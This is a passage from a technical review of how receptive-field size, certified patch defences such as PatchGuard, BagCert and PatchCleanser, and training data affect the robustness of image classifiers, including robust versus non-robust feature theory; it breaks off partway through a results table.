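Another experiment by Wang and colleagues supports that reply only in part. They replaced the patchify stem with four 3×3 convolutions of stride 2, which produce the same 14×14 grid but give each position a receptive field 31 pixels wide instead of 16. Average accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet rose from 11.6% to 16.5%, close to the 16.9% achieved with patches. The mCE fell only from 48.7 to 48.0, while patches brought it down to 43.7. A coarse grid with a wide receptive field seems to help when texture is misleading, but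 resistance to noise and blur must come from something else about the patches.

On ImageNet-A, by contrast, the four improved variants scored lower than DeiT-S, between 11.8% and 14.0% compared with 19.9%. Enlarging the input from 224 to 320 pixels narrowed the gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the objects in ImageNet-A are unusually small. If so, early layers that merge large areas may lose them.

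### State-space models and the evidence since 2024

Newer designs can use information from across the whole image without attention or huge kernels. VMamba, the most studied in this literature, is a state-space model. It processes the grid positions in sequence along several paths, keeping a running summary that lets distant parts of the image influence each other. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) reports that VMamba withstands adversarial attacks better than transformers. Larger versions gained relatively little robustness to attacks, corruptions or the images in ImageNet-A.

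A later benchmark, *CNS-Bench* (2025), gradually increases a shift such as cartoon or painting style and records where each classifier begins to fail. VMamba did better than transformers and convolutional networks of comparable ImageNet accuracy. Transformers with modern training did better than modern convolutional networks at every severity. Larger models were more robust, partly because they were more accurate to begin with. For some shifts, the ranking of models changed as the shift grew stronger.

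Transformers outperform convolutional networks in *CNS-Bench*, as expected if wider fields improve robustness, but Liu and colleagues found the reverse when they compared ConvNeXt with Swin. A wider field can't explain VMamba's lead over transformers, since both already cover the whole image. None of these comparisons varies the width of the field within one design. The best evidence from experiments that do is still the kernel work of 2022 and 2024, which supports enlarging kernels from 3×3 to between 7×7 and 13×13. On Stylized-ImageNet, the wider field probably adds robustness beyond the gain in clean accuracy, but the experiments don't establish whether it does so on other benchmarks.

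## The case for a narrower receptive field

A patch attack, such as a sticker on an object, can affect only the units whose receptive fields overlap the patch, so most units are unaffected if those fields are narrow. Researchers have used this to prove, for particular images, that no sticker up to a given size can change the prediction. Narrow fields also lower accuracy on unaltered images, because a small region often shows too little of an object to identify it.

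### BagNet: classifying from small squares

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify images from small squares of them alone. Their network, BagNet, is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3×3 convolutions replaced by 1×1 convolutions, which do not enlarge the receptive field. The last convolutional layer has a theoretical receptive field 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.

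For each square of that width, BagNet computes 2,048 features, and a linear classifier turns them into one score per class. The network then averages each class's score across all the squares. This average doesn't depend on where the squares are, so an image of five unconnected wheels would give more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

With 17-pixel squares, the correct class was among BagNet's five highest-scoring classes for 80.5% of ImageNet images, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel squares, the figure was 87.6%. The loss of accuracy is clearer when only the top class counts. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) reports 56.5% for BagNet and 76.1% for ResNet-50. On ImageNette, a subset of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the paper reports 92.5%, 95.9% and 97.2% for the three field sizes, and 99.6% for ResNet-50.

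BagNet's scores also show which squares most influenced each prediction, and some of the cues are fragile. Evidence for the tench, a large fish, often came from fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the photograph. A narrow receptive field keeps a sticker's influence local, but it doesn't stop a network from learning cues like this.

Brendel and Bethge then asked whether ordinary networks also classify by adding up local evidence. Four of their tests used VGG-16, an older convolutional network without skip connections, and some also covered ResNets and DenseNets:

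- Class scores. VGG-16's scores correlated with BagNet's at 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88 for squares of 9, 17 and 33 pixels.
- Scrambling. A texture-synthesis method rearranged each image while roughly preserving its local statistics. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. The method does not work for ResNets or DenseNets.
- Interaction between parts. The researchers blanked out separate squares one at a time and then all together. In BagNet the separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect if the squares are far enough apart. VGG-16 came close to this for squares more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction.
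- Location of the evidence. Blanking the squares that mattered most to BagNet also lowered the confidence of ordinary networks, VGG-16's most of all.

VGG-16 therefore behaves much like BagNet and would lose little accuracy with a narrow receptive field. Better networks resemble BagNet less, which is consistent with the 20-point gap between BagNet and ResNet-50.

### How many features a patch can corrupt

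BagNet's final grid has one feature for each square, and the number of features that a patch can reach follows from three widths in pixels: the patch width p, the receptive field r, and the stride s between neighbouring squares. Along one side of the grid, feature i depends on the pixels from i·s to i·s + r − 1. A patch that starts at pixel a covers the pixels up to a + p − 1. The two ranges overlap exactly when

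a − r + 1 ≤ i·s ≤ a + p − 1

There are p + r − 1 whole numbers in that range, and at most one in every s of them is a multiple of s. The patch can therefore corrupt at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features per side, where the brackets mean rounding up.

A 32-pixel square patch covers 2% of a 224×224 image. In a BagNet with 17-pixel receptive fields and a stride of 8, the patch can affect at most 48/8 = 6 features per side. The feature grid is 26×26, so the patch can corrupt at most 36 of 676 features, or 5.3%. ResNet-50 has a theoretical receptive field 483 pixels wide and a final stride of 32. The formula gives 17 features per side, but the grid has only seven, so the patch lies within the receptive field of all 49 features.

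This count uses the theoretical receptive field because a proof must cover every patch, including one near the edge of the field that may hardly change the feature. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, a patch covering 3% of the image raised the share of ResNet-50's features that individually indicated a wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%. Shrinking only the effective field might weaken such attacks in practice, but it would not reduce the number of features the proof must treat as corrupted.

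The same attack caused ResNet-50 to misclassify 99.9% of the images, even though some features still pointed to the correct class. The network averages its features, and the patch produced a few scores large enough to dominate the average. The same can happen in BagNet, so BagNet alone does not guarantee robustness. A narrow receptive field limits how many scores an attacker controls, but a defence must also limit how much those scores can affect the prediction.

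### How PatchGuard proves a prediction safe

PatchGuard limits the attacker's influence by removing the most suspicious part of the grid before adding up the scores. In its default form it works as follows:

1. BagNet computes a grid of scores for each class, and PatchGuard sets negative scores to zero.
2. For each class, PatchGuard slides a window over the grid and finds the position with the largest total score. The window is as large as the area that a patch can corrupt, which is 6×6 in the example above.
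3. It removes the scores in that window, adds up the rest, and predicts the class with the highest remaining total.

To certify a clean image with a known label, PatchGuard checks each place where a patch could corrupt the grid. A 6×6 window has 441 possible positions in a 26×26 grid. For each position, the proof compares the highest possible score of a wrong class with the lowest possible score of the true class.

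Suppose a wrong class has a total score of t outside the corrupted window and the attacker raises its total inside the window to e. The attacker cannot change t. PatchGuard removes the window with the largest total, so it removes at least e, which leaves the wrong class with at most t, however extreme the patch is.

The attacker hurts the true class most by reducing all its scores in the corrupted window to zero. PatchGuard then removes the highest-scoring remaining window, so the true class can lose two windows of evidence. If the true class starts with 70 units of evidence and loses 12 to the attacker and 10 to the mask, it keeps 48. The prediction is safe from a patch at that position if every wrong class has less than 48 outside the corrupted window. If this holds at all 441 positions, the image counts towards certified accuracy.

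Xiang and colleagues tested three field sizes on ImageNette. For each size, the table gives the accuracies for a 2% patch and the number of features the patch can corrupt according to the formula.

| Receptive field | Features within reach | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 25 of 729 (3.4%) | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| 17 pixels | 36 of 676 (5.3%) | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| 33 pixels | 64 of 576 (11.1%) | 96.3% | 86.0% |

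Narrowing the field from 33 to 17 pixels raised certified accuracy slightly, but narrowing it to 9 lowered both clean and certified accuracy. With a very small field, few positions identify the object on their own, and the prediction depends on large scores at those positions. Capping every score at 5 lowered the accuracy of the undefended 9-pixel network from 92.5% to 73.8%, but that of the 33-pixel network only from 97.2% to 94.1%. The best field size is therefore a compromise between limiting how many features a patch can affect and keeping enough information in each feature.

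On the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, PatchGuard with the 17-pixel BagNet certified 32.3% of images against a 1% patch, 26.0% against a 2% patch and 19.7% against a 3% patch. Clean accuracy was about 55%, about 21 points below ResNet-50. Nearly all of that loss comes from the narrow field, since BagNet reaches only 56.5% even without the defence.

Certified accuracy also depended on training. When Xiang and colleagues masked the strongest evidence for the true class during training, certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image rose from 13.3% to 26.0%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The receptive field was the same in both cases, so about half of the certified accuracy depended on training the network to use more widely spread evidence.

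### Training for the certificate with BagCert

PatchGuard adds its masking to a network designed for ordinary classification. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) instead trains a small-field network, BagCert, directly for certification. BagCert scores each class as 0 or 1 at each position, so no single position can dominate the total and the defense doesn't need to search for a suspicious window.

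In the worst case, each corrupted position gives 0 votes to the true class and 1 to a rival. BagCert therefore certifies an image if, for every possible patch location, the true class's lead over each rival at the uncorrupted positions exceeds the number of corrupted positions. With 36 corrupted positions, the true class needs a lead of at least 37 votes at the remaining positions.

De-randomised smoothing, an earlier method by Levine and Feizi, requires a lead over the whole grid of more than twice the number of corrupted positions, which here means at least 73 votes. This rule assumes that the attacker removes votes for the true class at every corrupted position, even where there were none. BagCert's rule typically certifies about 3 percentage points more images with the same network.

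A 0-or-1 score changes in a single jump, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. Metzen and Yatsura replace the jump with a smooth curve during back-propagation and train the network to increase the true class's lead over the other classes.

On CIFAR-10, BagCert reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against a 5×5 patch, which covers 2.4% of the image. For a patch of that size, PatchGuard certified 47.3% of images with BagNet (83.9% clean accuracy) and 57.7% with a network that classifies narrow vertical strips (84.6% clean accuracy). BagCert certified all 10,000 test images in 43 seconds on one graphics processor.

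### Certified defences with a large receptive field

A defense can also obtain a certificate without a narrow field. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2022, masks parts of the image and then runs an ordinary classifier, whose field can span the whole image. The masks are chosen so that each possible patch is completely hidden by at least one of them.

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. On an attacked image, at least one mask hides the patch, and under that mask the classifier gives the correct label. If the labels under all the single masks agree, they must be correct. If some disagree with the majority, PatchCleanser adds a second mask to each of those masked images and accepts the minority label only if it stays the same under every second mask. A wrong label cannot pass this test, since one of the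 second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If no minority label passes, PatchCleanser keeps the majority label.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 54.6% and 26.0% for PatchGuard. PatchCleanser starts from a more accurate classifier, but that does not explain the whole gap, because its certified accuracy is 74% of its clean accuracy, compared with 48% for PatchGuard. PatchCleanser needs a network that still recognises a partly hidden object, and Chen and colleagues found that wide-field networks such as RepLKNet do this well, so a wide field can contribute to a certified defence against patches.

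PatchCleanser's main drawback is the computation needed to run the classifier on many masked copies of the image. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this computation by combining masking with a small receptive field. The first part of its network has a small field and runs once, producing a grid of features in which the patch can corrupt only a limited number, as in PatchGuard. PatchCURE then applies PatchCleanser's masks to this grid instead of the image, so only the remaining layers, which have a large field, run repeatedly.

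PatchCURE runs faster when the masking step comes later, because fewer layers have to run repeatedly, but an earlier step makes it more like PatchCleanser and usually more accurate. The fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended network and beat earlier defences of similar speed by 16 to 23 percentage points in clean and certified accuracy. Only the layers before the masking step need a narrow receptive field, so the final prediction can still combine information from the whole image.

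Newer work mostly develops the masking approach. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a single round of masks in which exactly k masks hide each possible patch. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of masks, rather than quadratically as in PatchCleanser. They report up to 13.4 points more certified accuracy than PatchCleanser, with almost no loss of clean accuracy relative to an undefended network.

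This gain needs independent confirmation, because the decision rule seems to have a gap. If the labels disagree, CertMask chooses a class that appears exactly k times, or the majority class if no class does. An attacker might design a patch that leaves k + 1 masked images correctly classified, rather than k, and gives all the others the same wrong label. The wrong class would then win as the majority. PatchCleanser's second round of masks rules out this kind of failure.

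Masking also works poorly if the classifier has not learned to classify partly hidden images. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of traffic-sign images with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. Training with masks raised this to 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. For a second convolutional network, the certified share rose from 1.7% to 53.5%. The experiment used 2,000 test images and one training run per setting, but the gains are too large for that to matter much. As with PatchGuard, training had a large effect on certification without changing the receptive field.

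Two other recent papers extend certification to new settings. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers images with several correct labels and guarantees that the classifier will still find a minimum number of them under attack. *MRCert* (2026) covers images that may already contain a patch when they reach the classifier, and measures how often a defence both recovers the correct label and proves the result. All of these certificates concern classification, but patches can also disrupt networks that label every pixel or estimate motion between video frames.

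### Why the argument fails for norm-bounded attacks

A norm-bounded attack can change every pixel slightly, so it affects all 676 features of the 17-pixel BagNet at once and leaves no clean features to outvote the corrupted ones. PatchGuard would have to mask the whole grid, and BagCert's condition could never hold because no votes would fall outside the corrupted area.

What limits the damage in this case is how strongly the output responds to small changes. For an ℓ∞ attack with limit ε, the largest change in an output y is approximately

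ε × Σ |∂y/∂x(i,j)|

where the sum runs over all pixels. These are the same derivatives that define the effective receptive field, but the sum depends on their total size and not on how widely they are spread. A network with a narrow field and large derivatives can be just as vulnerable as one with a wide field and small derivatives. Averaging over many squares does not help much either, because the attacker can push the score of every square in the same harmful direction. A narrow field might still happen to reduce the total, but the patch argument gives no reason to expect it.

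### Narrow fields in medical image reconstruction

A narrow receptive field may also help under distribution shift, but for a different reason, since there is no attacker to confine. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* makes the argument for medical scans. Scans of knees, brains and chests look different overall, but their local statistics, such as the differences between neighbouring pixels, are similar. A network that uses only local structure might therefore work better on a part of the body that was not in its training data.

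The task is to reconstruct an image from an incomplete scan. Many images fit the recorded data, so a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, helps select a realistic one. The method alternates between improving the image with this network and correcting it to match the scanner's measurements. The experiment compares networks with four receptive field sizes, plus a version of the largest-field network with self-attention added.

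All the networks in the table were trained on knee scans made with one magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) setting. They were tested on 100 images of the same kind, 100 knee images made with a setting that suppresses the signal from fat, and 100 brain images. Each score is an average over five patterns of incomplete measurement, given in decibels (dB), and higher is better. A gain of 1 dB means the average squared error is about 21% lower.

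| Receptive field | Knee, as in training | Knee, fat suppressed | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 640 pixels, with attention | 31.80 | 29.85 | 31.40 |
| Over 640 pixels | 31.94 | 30.08 | 31.58 |
| 331 pixels | 31.73 | 30.07 | 31.66 |
| 143 pixels | 31.77 | 30.06 | 31.61 |
| 49 pixels | 31.60 | 30.40 | 31.55 |

The 49-pixel network did best on the fat-suppressed knee scans, beating the standard network, which includes attention, by 0.55 dB (about 12% less squared error). The largest network without attention trailed the 49-pixel network by 0.32 dB on those scans and was slightly better on brain scans. With a second reconstruction method, the 49-pixel network beat the largest one without attention on all three sets, by 0.1 dB on the familiar knee scans, 0.5 dB on the fat-suppressed ones and 0.3 dB on the brain scans. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* also reports that smaller networks were preferable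 on computed tomography (CT) scans of the head after training on chest scans.

These gains are small compared with the variation between images, which has a standard deviation of about 2 dB for the first method. The gains may still be reliable, because every network reconstructed the same images. The spread of the per-image differences between networks would be a better measure of reliability, but the published averages do not show it.

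The researchers narrowed the receptive field by removing the levels of the network that work on coarser grids, which also removed layers and parameters. The smaller networks may have done better on unfamiliar scans because they had less capacity to memorise details of the training set, rather than because their receptive fields were narrower. Separating the two explanations would require comparing networks of equal size with different receptive fields.

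Changing the training data sometimes helped more than narrowing the receptive field. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* also trained the networks on photographs of celebrities' faces. On fat-suppressed scans with one-eighth of the measurements, this raised the largest network without attention from 29.76 to 31.02 dB and the 49-pixel network from 30.24 to 31.00 dB, eliminating the narrow field's advantage. With one-quarter of the measurements, the 49-pixel network trained on faces remained ahead, at 31.86 dB compared with 31.29 dB.

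Networks trained on faces can reconstruct knees because the measurements determine much of the image's overall structure. When the reconstruction relied much less on the measurements, faces began to appear in the scans. Without any measurements, networks with 49-pixel and 143-pixel receptive fields generated realistic local detail but no coherent anatomy. An image classifier has no separate measurements to supply the overall layout, so it may lose much more from a narrow field than a reconstruction network does.

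## The case for changing the features a network relies on

BagNet used fingers against a greenish background as evidence for a tench. A wider receptive field would not have prevented this, because fingers do help to identify tench in ImageNet. Training reinforces any cue that predicts the label, even if the cue becomes unreliable under noise, an attack or a change of style. If these fragile cues cause the failures, the remedy is to change the training images or targets rather than the network's kernels, depth or input size.

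The case for changing the features a network relies on is easier to test than the case for wide or narrow receptive fields. Researchers can train one architecture twice on different data and compare the results, whereas changing the receptive field usually also changes the number of parameters or the amount of computation.

### Training on pictures without useful texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built a training set called Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Because the choice is random, the new texture doesn't indicate the picture's class. They used AdaIN, which passes both pictures through a trained network, gives each channel of the photograph's features the mean and spread of the painting's, and converts the result back into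 an image. A repainted lemur keeps its outline and the arrangement of its parts, but brushstrokes may replace its fur.

To check that this removed the local cues, Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets on the new pictures. The table shows how often the correct class was among the five highest-scoring ones.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
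| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Small squares of a stylized picture evidently hold little information about its class. ResNet-50, which can combine distant parts of the picture, loses only 14 points. A network therefore needs a fairly wide receptive field to learn from these pictures, so changing the features and widening the field may work best together.

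Training on stylized images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, compared with 96% for people. Geirhos and colleagues then measured the effect on clean accuracy, mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C, and object detection on Pascal VOC, which requires locating objects as well as naming them.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | Detection score |
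|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6 | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet alone | 76.7 | 73.8 | 75.1 |

Training on both sets gave the best result on corruptions. It lowered the error on 13 of the 15 kinds, all except zoom blur and brightness, and reduced clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. None of the corruptions appeared in training. The network is therefore more robust both in absolute terms and relative to its clean accuracy.

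Training on stylized pictures alone lowered the error on Gaussian noise from 79.8 to 71.2, but raised it from 79.9 to 90.9 on zoom blur and from 76.8 to 89.3 on JPEG compression. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings add fine detail and lead the network to rely on sharp edges, which blur removes. The overall mCE hardly changed even though clean accuracy fell by 16 points, so the corruptions added much less to this network's error, but its overall accuracy on corrupted images did not improve.

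The networks in the last three rows started from ImageNet-trained weights and were trained further, while the ordinary ResNet-50 had no extra training. The extra training could explain the 0.6-point rise in clean accuracy in the last row, but it is a poor explanation for the lower corruption error, because a final round of training on ordinary photographs raised the mCE from 69.3 to 73.8. The stylized images probably lowered the corruption error. However, style transfer also makes the training images more varied, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of relying on shape.

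### Why the most accurate classifier can be fragile

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a small mathematical model in which high accuracy requires fragile features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1.

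With p = 0.9, d = 400 and η = 0.1, the sign of the strong feature gives the right label 90% of the time, and the sign of a single weak feature only 54% of the time. But the average of all 400 weak features has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/√400 = 0.05. This mean is two standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average is right with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, where Φ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

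If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.2, shifting all the weak features towards the wrong class moves the mean of their average from 0.1 to −0.1, and accuracy falls to Φ(−2), or 2.3%. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps its sign and remains 90% accurate. Averaging the weak features is more accurate than using the strong one only if the attacker can shift each feature by less than about 0.036.

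Combining the features more cleverly does not solve the problem. When the attacker shifts each weak feature by 2η, the weak features have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. An attacked example whose strong feature matches its label is then indistinguishable from an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature does not match its label, so a classifier that gets the first right must get the second wrong.

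Unaltered examples with a wrong strong feature make up a share 1 − p of the data, so a classifier with clean error δ can misclassify at most δ/(1 − p) of them. The attacked examples that resemble them make up a share p. Including the remaining examples does not raise the limit, so

accuracy under attack ≤ p × δ / (1 − p)

With p = 0.9, the limit is 9δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 9% accuracy under attack, while one with 90% clean accuracy can keep all 90%. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that which outcome a linear classifier reaches depends on the training objective. If η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training gives accuracy p both on clean inputs and under attack.

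The trade-off does not come from a shortage of data, since the calculation uses the true distribution. It depends on three other assumptions:

- The strong feature is imperfect. With p = 1, it would give perfect accuracy with or without the attack.
- No other robust feature exists. Photographs may contain many robust cues that together identify the object, and human vision suggests that they do. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle features that people ignore. They add that a network may rely on such features even where a robust and accurate classifier exists.
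- The attacker can shift all the features at once. An ℓ∞ limit allows this at no extra cost, but an ℓ2 limit does not. With an ℓ2 limit just above 1, an attacker could reverse the strong feature completely, but could shift each of the 400 weak features by only about 0.05, which would leave their average about 84% accurate.

The last of these assumptions affects the meaning of "robust" as well as the theorem. In the same model, the strong feature is the robust one against ℓ∞ attacks and the average is the robust one against ℓ2 attacks, so a feature is robust only with respect to a given set of changes.

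Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that correlated weakly with the label, while adversarial training ignored them. In this simple case, ordinary training on only the strongly correlated pixels was enough to produce a robust classifier. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

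### Robust and non-robust features in photographs

Pixels that correlate strongly with the label are easy to pick out in centred digits, but photographs have no such list of features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, therefore defined features more generally and used trained networks to separate them. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

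E[ y × f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation remains positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change δ for each image:

E[ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. In the worked example, the strong feature has a 0.8 correlation with the label, and an attack of size 0.2 lowers it to 0.6. The rescaled average of the weak features has a correlation of 0.89, which the same attack changes to −0.89. Ordinary training rewards correlation measured without an attack, so it favours the average.

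Ilyas and colleagues first built a training set that mostly contains robust features. They started from an adversarially trained network and treated the values in its last layer before the class scores as robust features. For each training image, they picked an unrelated image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until its values in that layer matched those of the training image. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Features that the robust network does not use should still come from the unrelated image, so they should carry no information about the label.

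A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate on the original CIFAR-10 test set and had substantial accuracy under attack. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a normally trained network as the source, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the source. The robustness therefore came from the data, though the new network was less robust than the adversarially trained one.

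They then built training sets in which only non-robust features point to the label. They chose a target class for each image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict the target, and relabelled the image as the target. To a person, the result looks like an almost unchanged picture of a dog mislabelled "cat". The target was random in one version of the set and depended on the true class in the other, so that, for example, every dog became a cat.

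| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes. In the fixed-target version, the visible features of a dog predict "cat" throughout training, so a network that relied on them would label real dogs as cats. The network still labelled 43.7% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, which means it had learned something from the perturbations that also applies to real photographs.

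The same idea explains why an attack computed for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks on ResNet-50.

A second mathematical model shows how adversarial training changes a classifier's reliance on features. Two classes form Gaussian clouds, and the classifier weights each direction by the distance between the class means divided by the variance that it has learned. Under adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit, a direction with true variance s has the learned variance

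s/2 + 1/λ + √( s/λ + s²/4 )

where λ becomes smaller as the allowed attack grows. With 1/λ = 0.1, a direction of variance 1 has a learned variance of 1.19, and its weight falls by 16%. A direction of variance 0.01 has a learned variance of 0.137, and its weight falls by 93%. Low-variance directions are useful because the classes hardly overlap along them, but a small change can carry an image from one class to the other. Adversarial training gives up most of this information.

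### Disputes over non-robust features

Gabriel Goh objected in 2019 that robust features might have leaked into the random-target set, because a perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues report that he found this could explain a small amount of the test accuracy. The objection is weaker for the fixed-target result, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Goh also noted that the formal definition allows a non-robust feature to combine a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but argue that networks trained on such features would not have succeeded on real images.

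Preetum Nakkiran's reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed attacks that do not transfer between networks. A network trained on the resulting images learned nothing that worked on real ones. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit no useful feature of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues agree that such cases exist. Their evidence suggests that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability, so removing those features should help but may not stop every attack.

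The same paper by Ilyas and colleagues describes non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, which may be too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which labels a computer had assigned. They did better than chance on most of the images.

Features that withstand attacks may not withstand distribution shift. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that high clean accuracy often depends on shortcuts that hold in one environment and fail in another, while features that cause the label remain predictive. This argument also implies that robustness can reduce clean accuracy, but the fragile features need not be the ones an attacker exploits. For example, the greenish background behind a tench would still be recognizable after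 a change of four brightness steps per pixel, but it would not help a network identify a tench on a kitchen table. Adversarial training could remove the non-robust features and leave such a shortcut in place.

### Which features gradient descent learns

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier is both robust and highly accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar data on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one. More recently, researchers have tried to explain this result by analyzing gradient descent itself.

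In *Feature Averaging*, Li and colleagues (2025) study a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each class consists of several clusters whose centres are all perpendicular to one another. For example, a "vehicle" class might consist of cars, boats and aircraft. They prove that gradient descent makes each hidden unit respond to an average of the centres in a class instead of learning the centres separately.

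Averaging makes a classifier fragile. Suppose there are k clusters, half in each class, with centres of length R. The averaging classifier sums the input's dot products with the centres of one class and subtracts its dot products with the centres of the other. At a cluster centre this total is R², and the combined weight vector has length R√k, so the decision boundary is only R/√k away. A classifier that compares the input with each centre separately puts the boundary halfway between two centres, at a distance of R/√2. With 100 clusters, the distances are 0.10R and 0.71R. Both classifiers label every centre correctly, but an attacker can fool the averaging one with a change one-seventh as large. The attacker does this by moving the input away from all the centres of its own class and towards all those of the other.

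Li and colleagues also prove that finer labels improve robustness without reducing accuracy. If the training labels name the cluster and not just the class, the network learns the cluster centres separately, and its outputs can be combined into a robust two-class classifier. The proof covers a small network on idealised data, so it identifies a possible cause of fragility in image classifiers but does not show how much of that fragility it explains.

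### Learning edges from an event camera

*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) changes the supervision in another way. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so an edge moving across the sensor produces a strong signal and a uniform surface produces none. A network trained on such recordings should therefore rely on contours more than on colour or fine texture, and the study tests whether an ordinary image classifier can acquire this reliance.

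The method is knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to match the class probabilities of a teacher. The teacher is a ResNet-34 trained on N-ImageNet, which its makers produced by showing ImageNet pictures on a monitor and recording them with an event camera. Every photograph therefore has a matching event recording. The student is another ResNet-34, which sees only the photographs. It minimises

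(1 − α) × CE + α × T² × KL

CE is the usual classification error against the true label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities for the photograph are from the teacher's for the event recording. The temperature T = 3 flattens both sets of probabilities so that the less likely classes also influence training. Multiplying by T² compensates for the weaker gradients this causes. The main student uses α = 0.2.

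Kihara and colleagues compared this student with the same network under six other kinds of training. The Canny student learned from a teacher trained on edge maps extracted from photographs by the standard Canny algorithm. The synthetic student's teacher was trained on the difference between two slightly shifted copies of a photograph, which roughly imitates event data. The colour test averages accuracy over ten rotations of the image's hues, and the noise test adds noise near the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent. For the transfer test, they froze each network and trained a new final layer on each of 19 other datasets.

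| Training | Clean accuracy | Rotated hues | ImageNet-Sketch | High-frequency noise | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 61.8 | 23.7 | 44.3 | 73.5 |
| Event distillation | 69.7 | 65.4 | 28.1 | 57.5 | 75.1 |
| Canny distillation | 71.1 | 66.1 | 27.9 | 35.6 | 73.7 |
| Synthetic-event distillation | 71.8 | 58.4 | 20.5 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Adversarial training | 66.0 | 50.6 | 21.3 | 64.5 | 71.7 |
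| Training with Gaussian noise | 74.4 | 62.6 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 72.7 |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 72.2 | 62.3 | 30.8 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

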